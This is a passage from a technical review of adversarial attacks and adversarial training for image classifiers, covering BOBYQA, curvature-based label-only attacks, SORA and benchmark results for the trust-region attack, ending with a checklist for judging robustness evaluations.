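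### Working on groups of pixels

Even a linear model of a whole CIFAR-10 image needs 3,073 queries. The attack therefore changes 50 variables at a time and holds the rest fixed, so each model needs only 51. It starts with the pixels whose brightness differs most from that of their neighbours, an order that worked better than a random one in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Order matters because one pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 62 groups and roughly 3,400 queries. Under the 3,000-query limit used in the main comparison on this dataset, the attack never reaches some pixels.

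On ImageNet, changing 50 of an image's 268,203 pixel values has almost no effect. The attack first divides each colour channel into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, giving 48 variables in all, and changes every pixel in a block by the same amount. It then repeatedly halves the width of the blocks, keeping the changes it has already made.

Ughi and colleagues also tested whether including curvature justified the extra queries. With 101 samples instead of 51, the first model can include the curvature along each of the 50 variables, though not their interactions. On an MNIST image, this model reduced f no more than the linear one did and took about twice as many queries to build, so they used the linear model in their experiments. Despite its name, the BOBYQA attack is in practice a first-order trust-region attack with an estimated gradient.

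Their first comparison used a small CIFAR-10 network, 3,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.02. BOBYQA succeeded 1.15 times as often as the Square attack, which changes random square patches by the full budget. On the same network with defensive distillation, BOBYQA succeeded 1.59 times as often.

A larger comparison later that year was less favourable to BOBYQA. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared it with four other attacks on ResNet-50 networks. The strongest of the four were Square and the Parsimonious attack, which switches groups of pixels between the largest increase and the largest decrease the budget allows. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

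| Network | Budget | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

BOBYQA did best with small perturbation budgets on ImageNet, where its final success rate at the smallest budget was 1.42 times Square's. It also led at small budgets on CIFAR-10 when the attacks could change only the 1,000 pixels with the most local contrast. Ughi and colleagues point out that a linear model is more accurate over a smaller range. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with all pixels available and a budget of only 0.005, Square had a 20% success rate, 1.5 times that of either rival. Square's collapse on the defended ImageNet network is a good reason to run more than one kind of query attack before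 calling a classifier robust.

The loop printed in the later paper for each group of pixels omits the trust-region radius and the ratio test. It returns the minimiser of the last quadratic model without querying the classifier at that point. A reimplementation should return the best image it has queried.

### Estimating curvature from labels alone

Some classifiers return only the predicted label. An attacker can then tell which side of the boundary an image is on, but has no values of f with which to build a model or compute ρ. Some recent attacks instead model the shape of the boundary. They build on CGBA, a 2023 attack that, like Brendel-Bethge, starts from a misclassified image on the boundary.

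CGBA adds small random perturbations to that image and checks the label each time. It adds up the perturbations that leave the image misclassified and subtracts the others, which gives a rough direction into the misclassified region. This direction and the line from the current image back to the original define a plane, in which CGBA searches along a semicircle with that line as its diameter. If the boundary is flat, its closest point to the original lies on this semicircle, because the angle in a semicircle is a right angle.

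The *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (CDBA), from 2025, allows for a curved boundary. The semicircular search supplies a second boundary point, and CDBA assumes that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. For each circle through the two points, the attack can calculate the point closest to the original image, and these points form a path. A binary search along the path, using only labels, finds where it crosses the real boundary. That crossing is the next image, and it identifies the circle and hence the curvature.

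The attack measures curvature relative to the current perturbation, so a value of 1 means that the circle's radius equals the perturbation's length. These values are not directly comparable with the Hessian's curvatures.

The extra search uses queries, so CDBA first tests a single point on the path and returns to the semicircle if that point is correctly classified. A second setting flattens the path to keep the attack out of poor local minima. On 100 pairs of ImageNet images, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a chosen target class, CDBA's mean ℓ2 perturbation after 1,000 queries was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H, the version of CGBA for chosen targets, and 89.1 for plain CGBA. Without the flattening, CDBA's mean was 64.2. Modelling curvature reduced the perturbation by less than 2% relative to the best earlier attack.

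Boundaries around a chosen target class seem more sharply curved than those around the original class. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a related black-box attack paper, credits CGBA with demonstrating this difference and adapting its search to it. CDBA's measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show the same difference. Yet attacks without a chosen target still converge faster, so low curvature alone doesn't mean a classifier is hard to attack.

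TtBA, an attack reviewed in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, uses curvature to detect when it has reached a local optimum. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves CGBA's search from pixels to a compressed representation of the image, aiming to make the changes look less like noise.

### A quadratic step for adversarial training

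Yao and colleagues also tried a full trust-region attack in adversarial training, where it computes several gradients per image. The methods that need the least computation use a single FGSM step instead, but the model's accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero within a few epochs while its accuracy under FGSM rises. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Teymourian and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fixed step length. A network can learn to resist perturbations of exactly the length it trains on but remain vulnerable to shorter ones. In one overfitted network, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Their method, SORA (ICML 2026), therefore adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss.

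With f as the negative of cross-entropy and s = sign(g), the step is d = −αs. If s·Hs is positive, the earlier formula for the ℓ∞ box puts the quadratic model's lowest point at α = ‖g‖₁/(s·Hs). SORA estimates s·Hs from the gradient g₊ after a step of known length a. For a quadratic, g₊ = g − aHs, so

s·g₊ = ‖g‖₁ − a s·Hs

Solving for s·Hs and substituting gives

α = a/(1 − v), where v = s·g₊/‖g‖₁

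The number v is the fraction of the original slope that remains at the end of the step. For example, let g = (3, −1) and a = 0.01, and suppose the gradient after the step is (2.3, −0.9). Then ‖g‖₁ is 4, s·g₊ is 3.2 and v is 0.8. The slope has lost a fifth of its value over a step of 0.01, so at that rate it reaches zero at 0.05, which is the step length the formula gives. If v is 1 or more, the slope is not flattening and SORA uses the maximum length.

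Training already computes both gradients. SORA uses the first to create the adversarial image and gets the second from the backward pass that updates the weights, extended by one layer to reach the pixels. Because the second gradient is available only after the image has been made, SORA keeps a running average of v over recent batches and uses it to set one length for the entire next batch.

In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace *a* in the formula with the constant 0.02 and cap the step length at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the cap is about 0.063, and the formula reaches it whenever *v* is above about 0.68. The rule therefore shortens the step only after the average slope has fallen by almost a third. This helps explain why SORA used the maximum length through nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training.

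Each image also starts with a random perturbation within the budget, and each pixel gets a random step length between zero and the computed value. The algorithm then clips the image to the valid pixel range but not to the budget, so a pixel can move by up to three times the budget. This is acceptable for making training images but not for testing at a stated budget.

The researchers removed one component at a time from SORA on PathMNIST, the set of medical tissue images. The table gives the trained network's accuracy without an attack and under ten-step PGD:

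| Version | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| No random step lengths | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| Step size clamped | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| No computed step length | 89.93% | 17.23% |

On this dataset, the computed step length accounts for most of the benefit, although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise variety as well. Removing the random lengths reduced accuracy under PGD by only 0.21 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the full method, SORA, kept 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST, while two other fast training methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept about 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA kept 18.56% and the other two kept 15.52% and 17.18%.

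SORA keeps the quadratic model but never tests a step, so it trains on every image it makes, even if the loss went down. The quantity v is closely related to the acceptance ratio. For a quadratic f and a step of equal length in every pixel, the linear model's ρ is (1 + v)/2, so a v of 0.68 corresponds to a ρ of 0.84. But SORA averages v over many images and applies it to later ones, so it cannot catch a failure on a particular image. One weak image does little harm in training, but in a robustness test it would count as a failed attack. Anyone who uses the formula for testing should compute ρ for each image and retry poor steps at a shorter length. The two forward passes already give the loss at the start and end of the step.

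## What tests show about speed, strength and failure

Most published measurements of the trust-region attack come from two sources. When Yao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2018, they compared it with DeepFool, FGSM and CW, and found it about as strong as CW and much faster. Cinà and colleagues later tested it alongside 19 other attacks in AttackBench. It was again fast on an undefended network, but the ℓ2 version failed on most images when the network was strongly defended.

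### The 2018 comparison

Yao and colleagues attacked eight undefended networks, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They included AlexLike, a small convolutional network with ReLU activations; AlexLike-S, the same network with Swish activations; and WResNet, a wide residual network. The tests covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 50,000 ImageNet images, and each attack had to bring accuracy below 0.1%.

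These are the average relative perturbations in the ℓ2 norm when the attack aims at the nearest class:

| Network | DeepFool | CW | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexLike | 1.67% | 1.47% | 1.49% | 1.49% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexLike-S | 1.74% | 1.57% | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.80% | 0.62% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, WResNet | 0.89% | 0.66% | 0.73% | 0.72% |
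| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.20% | 0.31% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

For scale, a CIFAR-10 image whose pixels are all 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, so 0.66% of it is about 0.18.

The worst case is the largest perturbation that any correctly classified image required:

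| Network | DeepFool | CW | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexLike | 11.5% | 9.70% | 9.13% | 9.09% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexLike-S | 11.0% | 8.59% | 9.48% | 9.46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5.60% | 3.12% | 3.97% | 3.96% |
| CIFAR-10, WResNet | 5.79% | 4.51% | 4.43% | 4.34% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 4.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
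| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the fixed-radius attack's average perturbation was at most 11% larger than CW's and 10% to 18% smaller than DeepFool's. On ImageNet, it had the smallest average perturbation on all four networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, Yao and colleagues compared the attack with iterated FGSM instead of CW. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version's average perturbation was 26% to 41% smaller than FGSM's and 9% to 18% smaller than DeepFool's.

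The difference in speed was much larger. On a Titan Xp graphics card, the trust-region attack took 1.02 seconds on average to fool ResNet-50 on one ImageNet image, against 27.04 seconds for CW. At those rates, 50,000 images take about 14 hours instead of nearly 16 days. The attack was about 15 times faster than CW on AlexNet, 27 times faster on DenseNet-121 and 37.5 times faster on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, it was up to 14.5 times faster. DeepFool was even faster than the trust-region attack, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, but it needed larger perturbations.

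They also name a third criterion, whether the images fool other networks, but report no results for it.

### Fixed against adaptive radius

The hand-tuned fixed radius and the untuned adaptive one gave almost the same averages. Their worst cases were also close on CIFAR-10, but the adaptive radius had a larger worst case on every ImageNet network, with the widest gap on VGG-16.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack defeats ResNet-50 with a relative perturbation of at most 1.5%. That is the worst case with a hand-tuned fixed radius, while the adaptive version needed up to 2.3%. The reported times are averages over attack runs, so they exclude the time taken to tune the radius. A tester with a new network would have to tune the radius or accept the adaptive version's larger worst case.

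According to the introduction, the adaptive radius is a way to speed up the attack, but in the CIFAR-10 results it is slightly slower than the fixed radius. Both can be true, because a fixed radius tuned for one network is hard to beat on that network.

### Two doubts about the comparison

On all four ImageNet networks, CW's average perturbation was larger than DeepFool's. This is surprising because DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the boundary, whereas CW keeps shrinking the perturbation. But CW's worst-case perturbations were much smaller than DeepFool's. CW probably worked well on the difficult images but did not finish shrinking the perturbations on the easy ones, perhaps because it used too few search rounds for its penalty weight or too large a learning rate. Yao and colleagues report using an early version of the Foolbox library but don't give its settings.

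AttackBench supports this suspicion. On its undefended CIFAR-10 network, four of the five CW implementations scored between 85 and 96 out of 100, while the three DeepFool implementations scored between 48 and 67. AttackBench used a different network and much smaller images, so these scores don't prove that the 2018 settings were poor. But the claim that a trust-region attack matches CW on ImageNet is based on a CW run that was probably weaker than it should have been.

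The effect of better settings on the speed-up is less clear. More search rounds would make CW even slower, while a better learning rate might make it both faster and stronger. CW's running time depends mostly on how many steps the user allows, so a figure such as 37.5 applies to only one configuration.

The second doubtful claim is that the attack needs perturbations up to 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's. The text of the 2018 preprint says this figure is for the worst case on WResNet in the ℓ2 norm, when the attack aims at the hardest class. But the accompanying table gives perturbations of 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust-region attack, a ratio of 1.4. The largest ratio in the preprint's ℓ2 results is about 3.7, for the worst case on VGG-16 with the hand-tuned radius. Yao and colleagues' abstract for the CVPR version repeats the speed-up over CW but doesn't mention the 3.9-fold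 gain.

In attacks targeting the hardest class, DeepFool's average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the trust-region attack's on all eight networks. Yao and colleagues did not run CW on this task.

### A small training test

Yao and colleagues also used the attack to generate training images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with batches of 128 images gave 83.50% accuracy. Adversarial training with batches of about 16,000 reached 87.79% using the ℓ∞ trust-region attack and 84.32% using FGSM. CW was too slow for this purpose, taking about 15 times as long as either attack.

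These percentages measure accuracy on unaltered images. The test did not measure whether the trained network resisted attacks, so it is not evidence that trust-region training improves robustness. Yao and colleagues present it only to illustrate why speed matters and leave thorough testing to later work.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

In AttackBench, published at AAAI in April 2025, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with default settings wherever possible. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks using the whole test set and four ImageNet networks using 5,000 images. They give detailed results for each network only on CIFAR-10, so the paper doesn't retest the 2018 ImageNet comparison.

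Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and, once an image reaches the limit, returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, which stops the search without crashing the attack. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return their last image instead of their best. CW's usual search is far longer, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it to fit.

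The optimality score compares an attack with the best result from all the attacks combined. For each image, the best result is the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The sizes of these perturbations give a curve of the network's remaining accuracy at each budget ε, and the attack under test has a curve of the same kind. The closer the areas under the two curves, the higher the score, and an attack that equals the best result on every image scores 100.

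When an attack fools the classifier on every image, the area under its accuracy curve equals its average perturbation. Suppose three images need perturbations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 0.1, then 67% up to 0.2 and 33% up to 0.3, so the area is 0.1 + 0.067 + 0.033, or 0.2. If the attack never succeeds on an image, there is no perturbation to average for it, and its effect on the area depends on how the calculation handles failures.

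The published optimality scores can be fairly high even for attacks that fail. The version of APGD in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it did not search at all. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, evidently the share of images that the network mislabels without an attack. Yet its optimality was 66.2 on that network and averaged 63 over the five CIFAR-10 networks. An optimality score in the 60s may therefore mean very little, and an attack's success rate has to be read first.

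### The trust-region attack in AttackBench

The five CIFAR-10 networks are:

- undefended, a standard WideResNet-28-10
- certified, trained so that some of its predictions are provably robust
- calibrated, adversarially trained to resist kinds of attack it has not seen
- k-winners, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so obscures its gradients
- diffusion-trained, adversarially trained with extra images from a diffusion model

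AttackBench lists two trust-region results for each network and norm without an explanation of how they differ. On every network, the pass counts for the *Adversarial Library* implementation fit about ten backward passes at the start, followed by one backward pass and either two or three forward passes per step. The first ten are consistent with choosing a rival class among CIFAR-10's ten. The extra forward pass probably computes the acceptance ratio ρ, which would make the version with two forward passes per step the fixed-radius attack and the version with three the adaptive one. The labels below rest on that inference.

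These are the ℓ2 results, with the fixed-radius figure first. Pass counts include both forward and backward passes. DDN succeeded on every image and used about 2,000 passes.

| Network | Mislabelled without attack | Success | Optimality | Passes | DDN optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 99.6% / 100% | 89.1 / 87.6 | 406 / 81 | 98.0 |
| Certified | 61.0% | 77.9% / 77.7% | 70.2 / 50.0 | 543 / 502 | 88.7 |
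| Calibrated | 10.1% | 100% / 100% | 79.6 / 74.0 | 147 / 65 | 98.0 |
| k-winners | 34.5% | 58.8% / 55.0% | 73.4 / 44.8 | 927 / 985 | 83.2 |
| Diffusion-trained | 7.6% | 37.5% / 38.6% | 74.7 / 59.1 | 1,589 / 1,417 | 96.6 |

On the undefended network, the fixed-radius attack used 265 forward and 141 backward passes per image, about a fifth of DDN's total. The adaptive version used 54 and 27, about 4%, and scored only 1.5 points lower on optimality than the fixed-radius attack. It also offered a better trade-off between strength and speed than DeepFool. Foolbox's DeepFool scored 67.2 with 161 passes and took almost twice as long as the adaptive version. The authors' own DeepFool code reached the same score with only 28 passes but took three times as long, perhaps because it doesn't process images in batches.

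CW was stronger here than in the 2018 tests, even with fewer steps. The *Adversarial Library* version scored 96.0 on the undefended network, but took 4.4 times as long as the fixed-radius attack and 24 times as long as the adaptive one. The trust-region attack is therefore still much faster than CW, but its perturbations no longer match CW's.

The comparison with DDN is not quite fair to either attack. The trust-region loop stops at the first wrong label, however many passes remain, while DDN uses all its passes to shorten the perturbation. The results don't show how well DDN would do with 81 passes, or how much the trust-region attack would gain by using its remaining passes to shorten its perturbation.

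The fixed radius scored higher than the adaptive one on all five networks. In these tests, the acceptance ratio reduced the number of passes on the easy networks but did not produce smaller perturbations. The overshoot described earlier is a likely reason, because a region that has grown during the attack makes the last step longer.

### Results in the ℓ∞ norm

The attack was much more reliable in the ℓ∞ norm. The table shows the version with two forward passes per step, probably the one with the fixed radius.

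| Network | Success | Optimality | Passes | Best optimality of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 84.9 | 24 | 99.5 |
| Certified | 99.6% | 88.1 | 147 | 97.8 |
| Calibrated | 100% | 77.5 | 18 | 99.0 |
| k-winners | 99.3% | 64.1 | 295 | 95.8 |
| Diffusion-trained | 100% | 92.1 | 171 | 99.8 |

Some version of APGD scored best on every network. On the undefended network, the best-scoring version used 1,366 passes, while the trust-region attack used 24, including 10 to choose the rival class.

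Except on the k-winners network, the attack scored worst where it took very few steps. The pass counts imply about 2 steps on the calibrated network, 4 on the undefended one and 53 on the diffusion-trained one. An attack with steps of equal length overshoots the boundary by half a step on average, which is a quarter of the whole perturbation after 2 steps and about 1% after 53. A smaller radius would reduce the overshoot but require more steps. Searching between the last two images once the attack succeeds would reduce it with less computation.

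### Why it fails on defended networks

The ℓ2 success rate of 37.5% on the diffusion-trained network includes the 7.6% of images that the network mislabels without an attack. The attack succeeded on about a third of the images that the network classified correctly, compared with 43% for the certified network and 37% for the k-winners network.

None of these failures is evidence that a network is robust. AttackBench doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so an attack can turn an image into a picture of something else. Cinà and colleagues therefore treat any failure under these conditions as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. DDN and Foolbox's CW fooled the diffusion-trained network on every image within the same limit.

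The most likely cause is that the radius was too small for the number of steps available, although this is an inference from the pass counts. The example command for CIFAR-10 in the README of *TRAttack* is an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 0.001. Suppose that AttackBench used the same value in the ℓ2 norm:

1. Choosing the rival takes about ten passes, and each fixed-radius step takes three more, so the limit of 2,000 allows about 660 steps.
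2. At 0.001 per step, the image can move an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.66.
3. The median perturbation that Brendel and colleagues found for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 0.72, so more than half of that network's images would be out of reach.

The other results are consistent with this explanation. On the undefended network, the attack took about 130 steps, so the perturbation would be at most 0.13. On the diffusion-trained network, it averaged nearly 1,600 passes even counting the quick successes, so most of the failures probably ran to the limit. With the same radius in the ℓ∞ norm, each step moves the image about 55 times as far, and the attack fooled every image on the diffusion-trained network. That result also makes a poorly chosen rival class or useless gradients less likely explanations, since either would probably have weakened the ℓ∞ attack too.

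The adaptive version's failures are harder to explain, because it could have enlarged its region yet failed almost as often, after an average of about 350 steps. Either an upper limit on Δ kept the region small or ρ rarely passed the threshold for growth. A tester could find out which by logging Δ and ρ for a few failed images.

In the k-winners network, a small change to the image can alter which activations survive in each layer and make the logits jump, so a linear model built from the gradient is accurate only over very short distances. DeepFool relies on such a model for the whole distance to the boundary. Foolbox's version fooled every image, but its ℓ2 optimality was only 0.9, meaning its perturbations were far larger than necessary. The trust-region attack's shorter steps seem to have prevented errors that large, but its ℓ∞ optimality of 64.1 was far below APGD's 95.8.

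### Differences between implementations

Yao and colleagues' code and the *Adversarial Library* version gave nearly identical success rates and scores, but the original made many more forward passes. With the fixed-radius attack on the undefended network in the ℓ2 norm, the original made 731 forward passes and the library version made 265. Both made the same number of backward passes, and the original took twice as long. It probably keeps running the classifier on images that already fool it until the rest of the batch is finished. The library version is the better choice for testers who want the attack for its speed.

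Other attacks varied much more between implementations. On ImageNet, APGD's average ℓ2 optimality was 95.9 in *Adversarial Library* and 36.2 in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy loss and the library used the difference of logits ratio.

The Brendel-Bethge attack did extremely badly in AttackBench, despite its strong results in its authors' tests. Foolbox's ℓ2 version had these results:

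| Network | Success | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4% | 26.5 | 634 | 0 |
| Certified | 61.1% | 40.9 | 637 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 81.6% | 78.5 | 571 | 178 |
| k-winners | 34.6% | 4.3 | 630 | 0 |
| Diffusion-trained | 8.6% | 4.3 | 646 | 2 |

On four of the networks, the attack's success rate is barely above the share of images that the network already mislabels. It also made almost no backward passes on these networks, so it rarely began its walk along the boundary. It seems to have used its forward passes searching for a misclassified starting image. On the calibrated network, where it often found one, it did about as well as the trust-region attack.

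Cinà and colleagues also report that a related coding fault crashes the original implementation if any image in a batch is still correctly classified after the search for starting points. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the method. A tester can avoid the problem by supplying the starting images, as Brendel and colleagues did.

### Newer results

No later benchmark appears to have rescored the trust-region attack. The AttackBench website describes the same 102 implementations and 815 comparisons as the paper. In *AttackBenchLib*, Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since turned the benchmark into a Python package with eight ready-to-run attacks, including the trust-region attack and SuperDeepFool, a newer relative of DeepFool. The package's page gives no scores. Anyone can now repeat the ℓ2 test on a defended network with a larger radius, which would settle the question raised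 above about step length.

Faster attacks also exist for testing at a fixed budget. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that lets the image leave the permitted region during the search and brings it back before the end. On 105 defended networks, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The comparison doesn't involve a trust-region attack, but it weakens the case for choosing one on speed alone, because CW, the benchmark for speed in 2018, is no longer the relevant one.

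### A checklist for judging a run

The checks below apply to a tester's own run and to published figures.

1. Read the success rate before the perturbation size. Suppose ten images need perturbations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. An attack that fools only the first four has an average of 0.25, while one that fools all ten at the smallest possible distance has an average of 0.55. The weaker attack looks more than twice as good if the report leaves out its failures. The report should also say whether the success rate includes images that the network mislabels without an attack.

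2. Without a perturbation budget, expect success on every image. Anything less points to the attack, its settings or its iteration limit. Multiply the largest radius by the number of steps to see how far the image could have moved, and compare the result with the distances that other attacks needed on similar networks.

3. Count forward and backward passes as well as seconds. Running time depends on the graphics card, the batch size and the quality of the code. The count should include the passes for choosing a rival class, computing ρ, retrying rejected steps and restarting the attack. Report any time spent on tuning separately.

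4. Keep the smallest successful image instead of the last one. When a trust-region attack first succeeds, bisect the line between the last correctly classified image and the first mislabelled one. Ten forward passes locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the final step, and every image on the line stays within the valid pixel range. Then run the classifier once more on the saved image to confirm its label, its distance from the original and its pixel limits.

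5. Combine several attacks and take the smallest perturbation found for each image. In AttackBench, no attack achieved the best result on every image across all the networks, so even the top-ranked ones left room for improvement. DDN and APGD are sensible partners for a trust-region attack in the ℓ2 norm, and APGD is in the ℓ∞ norm.

6. Check for gradient masking, which occurs when a defence makes gradients useless without making the classifier robust. Warning signs include an attack without gradients that succeeds where gradient attacks fail, a one-step attack that beats one with many steps, and a success rate that stays below 100% however large the budget. Repeating the run with the margin instead of cross-entropy, with random starting points and with gradients averaged over nearby images can show whether the network was robust or only hard to differentiate.
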